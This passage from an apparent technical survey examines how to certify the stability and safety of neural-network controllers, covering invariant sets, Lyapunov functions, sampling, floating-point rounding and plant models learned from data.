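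The method assumes a bounded state space and a continuous policy. Contrary to the paper, these assumptions don't imply that the policy is Lipschitz. For example, $\sqrt{x}$ is continuous on $[0, 1]$, but its slope is unbounded near zero. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, so this error doesn't affect them.

### Small gain implies the invariant-set conditions

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues states that whenever the small-gain conditions hold, so do the three conditions of their invariant-set theorem. Without modelling error, the proof sets every component of $\bar y$ to the small-gain bound and every component of $\bar u$ to $\gamma$ times that bound:

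$$y_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{g_w\,\bar w}{1 - \gamma\,g_u}, \qquad u_{\mathrm{ref}} = \gamma\,y_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The definition of the gain gives the output bound. For the feedback condition, each row of $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi)$ adds up to at most the peak-to-peak gain, so the left side is at most

$$g_w\,\bar w + g_u\,\gamma\,y_{\mathrm{ref}} = (1 - \gamma\,g_u)\,y_{\mathrm{ref}} + \gamma\,g_u\,y_{\mathrm{ref}} = y_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

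With modelling error, the proof solves two such equations together, one for the measurement and one for the signal that drives the error.

The converse is false even for continuous policies. For the plant with coefficient 0.5, the policy $u = -2.5\,y$, clipped to $\pm 0.25$, has a gain of 2.5 on any region around zero, so the loop gain is 5 and the small-gain test fails. The invariant-set theorem uses only the range $\pm 0.25$ and gives $|y| \le 2(0.3 + 0.25) = 1.1$. The Jacobian at the origin has eigenvalue $0.5 - 2.5 = -2$, so the origin is unstable even though the loop is bounded.

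Theorem 2 shows that suitable bounds exist, but a particular verifier may not prove them. Suppose two neurons with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(y + 4)$, and the policy is $h_1 - 0.6\,h_2 - 1.6$. For $y \ge -4$ the policy equals $0.4\,y$, and its gain is 0.4 everywhere. The small-gain bound for the same plant is therefore $0.6/(1 - 0.8) = 3$.

Interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent and bounds the action by $1.6\,c$ on $|y| \le c$, for $c$ up to 4. The feedback condition becomes $0.6 + 3.2\,c \le c$, which no positive $c$ satisfies, and the condition also fails for larger regions. On $|y| \le 3$ both neurons are always active, so CROWN would cancel them exactly and succeed. Given a proven gain $\gamma$, taking the smaller of $\gamma\,\bar y$ and the verifier's bound restores the guarantee of Theorem 2 with any verifier.

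Algorithm 1 may also stop before it reaches the bounds. For the policy $u = 0.475\,y$, the small-gain formula gives the limit of 12 directly, while the algorithm uses all 200 of its rounds without reaching it. The theorem also does not determine how much better the invariant-set method is when both methods succeed, so the 5.3-fold advantage on the cart-pole is only an experimental result.

### What boundedness leaves out

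Control theorists combine convergence and resistance to perturbation in one property, input-to-state stability:

$$|x[t]| \;\le\; \beta(|x[0]|, t) + \sigma\Bigl(\max_k |w[k]|\Bigr).$$

Here $\beta$ shrinks to zero as time passes, and also as the initial deviation shrinks. The function $\sigma$ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero. A single such statement gives a rate of convergence and covers all perturbation sizes for which it holds.

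An invariant set gives neither. It holds for perturbations up to one chosen $\bar w$. Finding a smaller set for smaller perturbations requires a new calculation, and the sets need not shrink to zero as the perturbations do. For the sign policy on the plant with coefficient 1.2, the smallest invariant interval found earlier is $|x| \le 0.5 + \bar w$, whose half-width stays above 0.5 however small the perturbation.

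Jumps can also invalidate a familiar way of proving input-to-state stability. One form of the proof bounds the next value of a Lyapunov function for every state and perturbation, while another only requires the function to fall when the state is large compared with the perturbation. In *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, Grüne and Kellett (2014) show by example that the two forms are not equivalent for discontinuous loops, and note that common methods such as model predictive control produce such loops. According to *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems* (2014), the second form is insufficient for these loops.

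To see why, suppose the next state is $0.5\,x$ if $|x| \ge |w|$, and 1 otherwise. The state halves whenever it is at least as large as the perturbation in absolute value, so the second form holds. But a perturbation of one billionth moves the state from 0 to 1. A tiny perturbation can't do this in a continuous loop at rest.

### A jump at the equilibrium

Boundedness does not imply stability, and for some policies stability cannot be proved. Let $f$ be the closed-loop map without perturbation, with $f(0) = 0$. If the origin is stable, $f$ must be continuous there, so stability cannot be proved for a policy that makes $f$ discontinuous at the origin.

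The proof uses only the first time step. Stability means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $|x[0]| < \delta$ implies $|x[t]| < \varepsilon$ at all times. At $t = 1$ this gives $|f(x[0]) - f(0)| < \varepsilon$ for every $|x[0]| < \delta$, so $f$ is continuous at 0.

Therefore, no method can prove stability if the policy jumps at the equilibrium and the jump reaches the state. (The jump might not reach the state if, say, two opposing actuators jump together and cancel.) Trajectories could still return to zero after an excursion. For example, if $f$ maps 0, 1 and $-1$ to 0 and every other state in $[-1, 1]$ to 1, then every trajectory from $[-1, 1]$ reaches zero within two steps and stays there. But even the smallest disturbance starts another excursion, so under persistent disturbances one can prove at most that the state stays bounded.

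The result concerns only the equilibrium. For example, the plant with coefficient 0.5 can be paired with a policy that outputs zero for $|x| < 0.25$ and pushes back with force 0.25 beyond that. The loop jumps at $\pm 0.25$, but any state closer to zero halves at every step, so the origin is asymptotically stable. Perturbations below 0.125 never carry such a state to the jump. Continuity is also not sufficient for stability, since a policy with the same dead zone leaves an unstable plant unstable at the origin.

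Ferrante and Valmorbida prove exponential stability for on-off controllers, so by this argument the closed loop in those cases must be continuous at the origin. Their Lyapunov function depends on which actuators are on, and at a switching boundary it takes a set of values, one for each possible combination of active actuators.

*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) certifies the stronger property that trajectories receiving the same inputs approach each other, wherever they start. Applying the one-step argument to two neighbouring states shows that the closed loop must then be continuous everywhere. The definition also assumes a forward-invariant state space, which an invariant-set method can supply.

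### Convergence without the policy's derivative

When Wang and colleagues argue that boundedness loses little under persistent perturbation, they leave out the size of the deviation. On the plant with coefficient 1.2 and perturbations of 0.01, the continuous version of the sign policy keeps any state that starts within 0.0125 of zero within that distance. The sign policy itself allows deviations of up to 0.51, about 40 times as much.

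Nested invariant sets recover part of what is missing. Under the sign policy with $|w| \le 0.1$, a state in $|x| \le c$ moves to one of size at most

$$\max(0.6,\; 1.2\,c - 0.4).$$

Starting from $c = 1.9$, this gives the intervals $|x| \le 1.88$, $|x| \le 1.856$ and so on, each inside the one before. After 15 steps every trajectory is in $|x| \le 0.6$ and stays there. This proves convergence to a set within a known time, even though the policy jumps at the equilibrium. The nested boxes described earlier do the same for continuous loops.

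A Lyapunov function $V$ generalizes this. In discrete time, $V$ must be zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller at the next state than at the current one. As *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) explains, the continuous-time condition multiplies the Jacobian of $V$ by the plant's velocity, so the verifier has to bound derivatives. In discrete time, it only has to bound $V(f(x)) - V(x)$. Neither condition contains the policy's derivative.

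For a policy with jumps, a convergence proof must establish a minimum decrease in $V$, because $V$ can fall at every step without the state converging to 0. For example, for $x \ge 0$, let the next state be $x/2$ if $x \le 1$ and $(1 + x)/2$ if $x > 1$. With $V = x$, the value falls at every step from every non-zero state. Yet from 2 the states are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and they converge to 1, where the loop jumps. A continuous loop can't behave like this, because the limit would be a fixed point, and $V$ can't fall at a fixed point.

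Several current methods already do. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, combine $V$, the plant and the policy into one function and let the verifier check that

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) + \kappa\,V(x) < 10^{-6}$$

over a box, with $\kappa = 0.1$ in their example. As long as the state stays in the box, $V$ falls by about 10% per step until it reaches about $10^{-5}$. The tolerance is necessary because the left side is zero at the equilibrium. The verifier can process tens of thousands of pieces of the box at once.

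A decrease over a region is not enough by itself to prove stability. Detailleur and colleagues give the example $x[t+1] = 2\,x[t]$ with $V(x) = \tfrac15(x^2 - 4)^2$. On $|x| \le 0.5$, $V$ decreases at every step from a non-zero state, yet the state moves away from zero. This happens because $V$ has a local maximum at the equilibrium instead of a minimum, and the state can leave the region.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule out both problems. They build $V$ from networks that are positive away from zero by design. They then find the smallest value $V$ could take just after the state leaves the verified region. All states in the region with a lower value form an invariant set, because $V$ would have to rise for a trajectory to leave. A Lyapunov proof on a region thus contains an invariant-set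 proof. Detailleur and colleagues also use the connection in the other direction. If the region is already known to be invariant, they can choose $V$ from a larger class of functions to prove convergence.

To check that $V$ decreases, Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells and use mixed-integer programming to bound the largest value of $V(f(x)) - V(x)$ in each. There are finitely many cells, so if every bound is negative, $V$ falls by at least some fixed amount per step. They leave out a small ball around the equilibrium and therefore don't claim asymptotic stability. A state in this ball can't move far from it in one step if the policy is Lipschitz, but if the policy is discontinuous, we need a separate bound on its output to limit where the state can go.

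When the policy jumps at the equilibrium, the excluded region can't be made arbitrarily small. Under the sign policy without perturbation, $V = |x|$ decreases only for $0.227 < |x| < 2.5$. States closer to zero can move out to $|x| = 0.5$, so the proof establishes convergence to the set $|x| \le 0.5$.

If the policy switches between controllers, one Lyapunov function may not work for all of them. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains one function per controller. Each function must decrease while its controller is active, and at every switch the new function must have a lower value than the old one. A solver searches for violations and adds them to the training data.

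Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, verify a network that imitates model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead. In one method, the Lyapunov function is the lowest cost of the remaining plan, and a solver checks that the network's action always reduces it. In their tests, this method certified more controllers than an earlier one based on the imitation error and a Lipschitz constant, but took more computation.

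Another method from Schwan and colleagues changes the controller near the equilibrium. The network acts until the state enters a small invariant set around the origin, where a stabilizing linear controller takes over. The combined policy may jump at the boundary of this set, but it is linear around the equilibrium, so they can prove asymptotic stability. Designers can also use this method to recover convergence for a network with jumps, provided the hardware can carry out the linear controller's small corrections without coarse rounding.

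### Bad trajectories that stay bounded

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) show in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* that a controller can be bounded and still fail at its task forever. The task they studied was to swing a pendulum up and balance it upright. They tested a deep neural network, a network with 10 neurons, and short formulas, some of which were fitted to the deep network's actions.

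In the simulator used for training, where a perfect score is 0, a published formula scored $-150$ on average and the deep network $-149$. With a different numerical scheme for the same equations, the formula's average fell to $-703$, while the deep network's was $-138$. Many of the formula's trajectories ended in cycles that never approached the upright position.

To prove that such a cycle exists, Cyranka and colleagues first find an approximate one numerically. They then use interval arithmetic to show that a version of Newton's method, started anywhere in a small ball around the approximate cycle, converges to a single exact cycle. They proved that one of their own formulas produces a persistent cycle even in the training simulator. Their search also found a trajectory that scored $-9869.6$ over 1,000 steps, or $-\pi^2$ per step, which is exactly what a pendulum hanging motionless straight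 down would score.

The pendulum's angle wraps around and the simulator clips its speed at 8, so its state is bounded under every controller. A certificate of boundedness would therefore be useless for evaluating a particular controller.

The second test, a cart that has to swing up its pole, gave mixed results. For a network with 25 neurons, they proved that a trajectory accumulates a penalty of at least 2.68 million over 2,000 steps under one numerical scheme. The bad trajectories that the search found for this network and for the formula involve growing speed, which a limit on the cart's speed or position could reveal. For the deep network, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, they proved that cycles exist close to the upright position. A boundedness certificate would allow these cycles, which would be acceptable in many applications.

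The proofs apply to simulators with particular time steps, and the worst behaviour they establish is that of the formulas and the small networks. They show that neither a good average score nor boundedness rules out such behaviour, but not that it is common in deep policies. A small invariant set around the upright position would rule out a hanging pendulum only for trajectories that start in the set, so a controller that has to swing the pendulum up also needs a proof that it reaches the set.

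### Comparison

Gradients remain most useful during training. Calafiore and El Ghaoui limit the network's internal weights after every update, which guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant. They then check the finished controller's stability separately and retrain if the check fails, because optimizing the controller and its certificate together is not convex. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the network to imitate a stabilizing linear controller, then train it jointly with $V$ on states that violate the decrease condition. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable, so training can also improve them directly.

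| Method | Requirement on the policy | Guarantee | Cost | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant set from output bounds | Proven output range; jumps allowed anywhere | State stays in the set forever, for perturbations up to one chosen size | Verifier calls; many more if the set must be split | Differentiable bounds, but poor gradients at jumps |
| Small gain | Finite gain; no jump at zero | Deviation at most proportional to the perturbation, up to a limit | Low once someone has proved the gain | Limits on weights keep the gain down |
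| Jacobian at the equilibrium | Derivative at one point | Convergence from nearby states, or proof of instability | One eigenvalue calculation | Imitating a stabilizing linear controller gives a good start |
| Matrix inequalities | Bounded ratio or slope for every neuron | Exponential convergence with a rate | Convex for a finished controller; grows with the number of neurons | Train, certify and retrain; joint design is not convex |
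| Grid with a Lipschitz constant | Proven Lipschitz constant | Bounds between grid points, often for a finite time | Grows quickly with the number of variables | Evaluated points can reveal failures to train on |
| Discrete-time Lyapunov decrease | Proven bounds on the decrease; no derivative | Convergence to the equilibrium, or to a small set if the policy jumps there | Search over the whole region | Policy and Lyapunov function trained together on counterexamples |

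## From the discrete-time model to the deployed controller

Most of the certificates so far apply to a model in which time advances in steps, the computer calculates with exact real numbers, and the plant obeys known equations. A real machine differs from this model in all three respects, and a certificate covers it only if the proof includes a bound on each difference.

### Nagumo's condition

The face checks from earlier, for loops in continuous time, are special cases of Nagumo's condition, which applies to closed sets of any shape. Let the closed loop be $\dot x = f(x)$, let $M$ be a closed set, and let $d(x, M)$ be the distance from $x$ to $M$. Nagumo's condition requires, at every boundary point $x$, that

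$$\liminf_{h \to 0^+} \frac{d\bigl(x + h\,f(x),\, M\bigr)}{h} = 0.$$

A short step along the velocity may leave $M$, but only by a distance negligible compared with the step's length. On a flat face, this means the velocity does not point outwards.

If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant near every state, each starting state has a single trajectory, and $M$ is positively invariant exactly when Nagumo's condition holds. Without a Lipschitz constant, a trajectory can leave the set even when the condition holds. For example, the set $x \le 0$ satisfies the condition for $\dot x = \sqrt{|x|}$ because the velocity at the boundary point 0 is zero. One solution starting at 0 is $x(t) = 0$, which stays in the set. Another is $x(t) = t^2/4$, since its velocity is $t/2 = \sqrt{t^2/4}$, and it leaves at once. For a continuous $f$ without a Lipschitz constant, such as this one, the condition guarantees only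 that at least one trajectory from each state in the set stays there.

Corners make the condition harder to check. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact test for sets of the form $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ is continuous and piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is. On region $i$, $h(x) = a_i \cdot x + b_i$. Apart from degenerate cases, the set is positively invariant if and only if

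$$a_i \cdot f(x) \ge 0$$

at every boundary point $x$ in region $i$, for every region that contains a whole piece of the boundary and not just a corner or edge of it.

An earlier exact method checked every combination of regions that meet at a boundary point, which is 1,023 combinations for ten regions. The new test needs at most ten checks at such a point, because the continuity of $f$ lets it treat the regions separately. Suppose the velocity at a corner points into the set overall but crosses one of the faces that meet there. The velocity is almost the same at nearby points on that face, so trajectories leave through it. Every face's inequality must therefore hold at the corner too.

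Because the test is necessary as well as sufficient, a violation proves that the set is not invariant. The test allows kinks in the set's boundary, but the closed loop must still be locally Lipschitz, which excludes discontinuous policies. Some continuous-time methods have even stricter assumptions. For example, *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requires a continuously differentiable policy, which also excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

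### What a jump does to continuous motion

The plant $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$ from the earlier examples describes the following continuous plant at intervals of one second, if the action is constant in between:

$$\dot x = 0.182\,x + 0.912\,(u + w).$$

If the sign policy $u = -0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$ could react instantly and $w$ were constant at 0.1, the velocity would be about $-0.36$ just above zero and about $0.55$ just below it, so the state would soon reach zero. It could not stay there, because $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$ and the velocity at zero is therefore 0.09. It could not move up either, because the velocities just above zero are negative. The equation therefore has no solution in the ordinary sense from that moment on.

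The mathematician Aleksei Filippov gave such equations a meaning by replacing the velocity at each state with a set of velocities:

$$\dot x \in \mathcal{F}(x) = \bigcap_{r > 0}\; \bigcap_{\mathrm{vol}(N) = 0} \overline{\mathrm{conv}}\; f\bigl(B(x, r) \setminus N\bigr).$$

Here $B(x, r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $\overline{\mathrm{conv}}$ adds all weighted averages and their limits. Because the definition leaves out sets $N$ of zero volume, the tie-breaking rule on the switching surface does not affect $\mathcal{F}(x)$. Where $f$ is continuous, $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains only $f(x)$. At a jump, it contains the velocities on both sides and everything between them.

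In the example, $\mathcal{F}(0)$ is the interval from $-0.36$ to $0.55$. It contains 0, so remaining at zero is a Filippov solution. Remaining there corresponds to applying $-0.5$ for 60% of the time and $0.5$ for 40%, which averages $-0.1$ and cancels the perturbation. With more state variables, the state can slide along the switching surface. Its velocity is then the weighted average of the velocities on the two sides that is parallel to the surface. A physical controller approximates sliding by switching rapidly.

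An invariance proof for Filippov solutions has to consider every velocity in $\mathcal{F}(x)$. In the earlier example where the velocity jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, $\mathcal{F}(0) = [0, 1]$ contains outward velocities, so the check correctly rejects the set $x \le 0$. But for the velocity $\sqrt{|x|}$, $\mathcal{F}(0)$ contains only 0, so the check wrongly accepts the same set. Both problems disappear if the set has a smooth boundary and every velocity in $\mathcal{F}(x)$ points strictly inwards at every boundary point. The velocities at all states close to the boundary then point inwards too, so no solution can cross it.

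With $|w| \le 0.3$, every interval $[-c, c]$ with $0 < c < 1$ passes this strict test under the instantaneous sign policy, so the controller could hold the state within 0.01 of zero. The discrete-time test gave 0.8 as the smallest possible $c$ for the same plant and policy, because a controller that samples once a second does not react to a crossing until the next sample. Sampling ten times a second would reduce the smallest $c$ to about 0.074. A continuous-time proof for a switching policy can therefore give a much tighter bound than its digital implementation can achieve.

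### Sampling and holding the action

A digital controller reads its sensors at times $0, \delta, 2\delta, \dots$ and holds each action until the next reading. Holding the action constant removes the difficulty with solutions, because a plant with smooth equations then has exactly one trajectory during each interval, even if the policy is discontinuous. The state one period later is therefore a well-defined function of the current state and the perturbation, and the one-step test applies to that function.

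The test covers only the sampling instants. Suppose a force $u$ pushes a unit mass with position $p$ and velocity $v$. If $p = 1$ and $v = 0.5$ at one sample and the controller holds $u = -1$ for a second, the position is 1 again at the next sample but reaches 1.125 in between.

Song and colleagues, who certify sets with invertible neural maps, close this gap in two steps. A verifier first bounds the actions that the policy can take in the certified set $M$. Because each action is constant during a period, standard methods can then bound how far the state moves from its last sampled value. If $E$ contains all these displacements and $U$ is the set of unsafe states, the continuous motion is safe if

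$$(M \oplus E) \cap U = \varnothing.$$

A trajectory must be in $M$ at every sampling instant and may enter the margin only between samples, so the enlarged set $M \oplus E$ is not a set of permitted starting states.

If the force on the mass is at most 1 and its speed at each sample is at most 0.5, the mass can move by up to $0.5\,\delta + 0.5\,\delta^2$ within one period. A tighter bound uses the fact that, under a constant force, the position follows a parabola, which deviates from the straight line between the two sampled positions by at most $\delta^2/8$. If every sampled position lies within $\pm 1$, the position always stays within $\pm(1 + \delta^2/8)$.

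| Sampling period | Margin from displacement | Margin from the parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 s | 0.055 | 0.00125 |
| 0.02 s | 0.0102 | 0.00005 |

Song and colleagues suggest that for a sufficiently short period one can drop the margin "empirically" and check only that $M$ contains no unsafe state. This approximation doesn't prove safety, because the margin is positive for every positive $\delta$ and the unsafe states may begin right at the edge of $M$. It is better to compute the margin than to drop it, because the full condition holds if the distance from $M$ to the unsafe states exceeds the margin.

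A more precise method, presented by Shen and Chou (2026) in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, uses CROWN to bound a neural controller's action at the sampling instant, then encloses the plant's motion until the next sampling instant in a polynomial plus an error interval. To prove that the error interval is wide enough, the method substitutes the enclosure for the solution in the integral form of the plant's equation. If the result has a smaller error interval than before, the enclosure is valid. If not, the method widens the error interval and repeats the check.

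Shen and Chou use these enclosures for planning and training over finite horizons. An invariant-set proof would need to show only that, over a single period, every motion starting in $M$ avoids the unsafe states and ends in $M$.

The discrete-time model must also be accurate at the sampling instants. Wang and colleagues derive their cart-pole model by Euler's method, which holds the starting velocity constant over each 0.02-second step. In this model, the fastest-growing deviation of an uncontrolled pole grows by 7.9% per step, compared with 8.3% in the exact solution of the same linearized equations. The Euler model thus slightly understates the instability, and a certificate for a physical cart-pole would have to include the difference in its modelling error.

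### Rounding in the deployed network

Most static verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers. Henzinger and colleagues recall that in 2020 Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner constructed a network that satisfies or violates the same specification depending on arithmetic precision, and observed such discrepancies in practical networks too.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example that one can check by hand. The network is

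$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2),$$

and its output must be at least 2.7 for the input $(0.749, 0.498)$. In real arithmetic the output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point, cutting off the remaining digits turns the inputs into $47/64$ and $31/64$. The output is then $1/64 + 171/64 = 2.6875$, which violates the specification. (The paper prints 2.6867.) Rounding the inputs to the nearest multiple of $1/64$ instead would give 2.75, which satisfies it. A proof about the deployed network therefore has to specify the rounding rule as well as the number of digits.

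Floating-point numbers have much finer steps, but a policy computed with them is still discontinuous. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the computed network is not Lipschitz even if the network is Lipschitz in exact arithmetic. Strictly speaking, a proof that applies a Lipschitz constant directly to the running controller therefore fails for every floating-point implementation.

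Murray measured how much this matters for image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations exactly and certifies that all images within a given radius of an image get the same label. For three normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search starting from the certified test images found none at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

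The result changed when Murray manipulated a digit classifier's weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the large intermediate values produce large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network labels differently. Similar changes to two other classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

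Rounding errors in normally trained networks may therefore be negligible, but a certification authority that receives a network from a vendor cannot assume so. Murray's remedy is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network, separately bound the difference between the real and computed outputs over the whole region, and add that bound to the required margin. This made little difference on most of the models tested, and each check still took milliseconds.

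The same remedy works for the invariant-set method. If a policy's computed action differs from the exact one by at most $e$ over the whole region, adding $e$ to the output bound $\bar u$ gives a valid bound for the deployed policy. For the stable plant with coefficient 0.5 and the policy $-0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(y)$, the certified limit would rise from 1.1 to $1.1 + 2e$. With 32-bit arithmetic and ordinary weights, this increase is usually tiny.

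A set with no slack fails the test for any positive $e$. Under the sign policy on the plant with coefficient 1.2 and $|w| \le 0.3$, the image of $[-1, 1]$ is exactly $[-1, 1]$, so an arbitrarily small additional error could push the state out of the interval. The interval $|x| \le 5/6$ has a slack of about 0.033.

A tiny error in the scores can make a discrete-action policy choose a different action. If each computed score is within $e$ of its exact value, the verifier can rule out an action only if some other action's exact score is higher by more than $2e$ throughout the region.

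### Proofs about the deployed arithmetic

Calculating $e$ requires knowing how the computer performs the arithmetic, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{53} + 1$, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network in real arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces.

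Szász and colleagues built neurons that detect the precision or the order of addition, and used them to trigger hidden misbehaviour. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same processor and software handled them one at a time. They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN. All eight certified images that a network misclassifies when it runs at a different precision from the verifier's. All eight also failed on a network with a very rare trigger based on the order of addition, although none of the environments tested activated that trigger.

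These networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show how often ordinary controllers misbehave this way. They do show that a network file alone does not determine what the controller will do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that ONNX, the file format most verifiers use, doesn't specify the order of operations. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose between algorithms for the same operation.

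According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation would be sound for a deployed network if it followed the exact order, precision and rounding rules of a deterministic environment. A small controller on a single processor core can meet this condition more easily than a large network on a graphics processor. Integer arithmetic also helps, since the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as no intermediate result overflows.

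Another approach is to verify the program itself. Sena and colleagues translate the network's source code, including its fixed-point or floating-point operations, into logical formulas for a solver. They verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. This covers the arithmetic that the code specifies, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code.

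Invariance proofs for conventional control programs already account for rounding. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) first proves in real arithmetic that a program's state stays in an ellipsoid. It then bounds the floating-point error in each component of the next state and checks that the rounded state is still in the ellipsoid. A neural controller needs the same check, using the verifier's bounds on the action instead of a linear formula.

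### Learning the plant from data

The remaining gap is between the plant and its equations. In their second cart-pole experiment, Wang and colleagues treated the nonlinear simulator as a black box. They recorded $N$ episodes of 30 steps each with random actions, and fitted the matrices of a linear model by least squares:

$$\min_{A,\,B}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{29} \bigl\| x^{(i)}[t+1] - A\,x^{(i)}[t] - B\,u^{(i)}[t] \bigr\|^2.$$

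To estimate the error of this fit, they generated 100 bootstrap samples, which imitate repetitions of the data collection, and fitted a model to each. For every matrix entry, they took the largest deviation from the original fit. These deviations form the matrices $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, and the certificate assumes

$$x[t+1] = A\,x[t] + B\,u[t] + \delta[t], \qquad |\delta[t]| \le \Delta_A\,|x[t]| + \Delta_B\,|u[t]|.$$

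This is the form of modelling error that Algorithm 1 accepts, with $\alpha$ containing both the state and the action.

With more episodes, the 100 fits agree more closely, so the assumed error shrinks and the certified region grows. At $N = 100$ (3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time), the region was very close to that of the true linearized model without any modelling error. The experiment shows that the certificate can tolerate a realistic amount of uncertainty about the matrices, but it does not test whether the error bound is correct for the nonlinear plant.

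Wang and colleagues say only that the bound holds "empirically" with high probability. The bootstrap measures how much the fit varies between samples, but the actual error can exceed the largest of 100 deviations. As a rough guide, if the actual error in each entry behaves like one more bootstrap deviation, it exceeds the other 100 with probability $1/101$. The cart-pole model has 20 entries, so the probability that at least one exceeds its bound could be as high as 20%. This uncertainty comes from the data collection and does not recur at every time step. The certificate holds forever if the bound is right, but may be false from the start if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues point to methods with stronger mathematical guarantees, but these require additional technical conditions.

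More data does not remove the error of fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose a plant's response to a tilt $\theta$ is $\sin\theta$, and the data evenly cover tilts between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ radians. With unlimited data, every bootstrap fit gives the same least-squares slope of 0.975, so the estimated error is zero, although the true slope at the upright position is 1. The bootstrap measures only how much the linear fits disagree, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

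A linear model with a fixed error bound is therefore valid only in some region. The difference between $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ is about 0.0025% of $\theta$ at 0.7°, the tilt limit in the main cart-pole experiment, but 0.7% at 12° and 10% at 45°. A 1% allowance for this term would be enough only up to about 14°. The cart-pole's equations also contain nonlinear terms that depend on the pole's angular speed, so the region must limit that speed as well as the tilt.

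The theorem of Wang and colleagues can use such a local bound, because its second condition requires the modelling error to stay within $\bar\delta$ only as long as $\alpha$ stays within $\bar\alpha$. This would involve choosing a region of states and actions, proving an error bound there, and making Algorithm 1 report failure if the algorithm's limits grow beyond the region. If the plant's equations are known, interval arithmetic or a Taylor expansion can supply the bound. For example, the sine satisfies $|\theta - \sin\theta| \le |\theta|^3/6$. If the equations are unknown, a finite set of measurements cannot rule out arbitrary behaviour between the measured points, so the proof needs an assumption about the plant, such as a known limit on how quickly its response can change.
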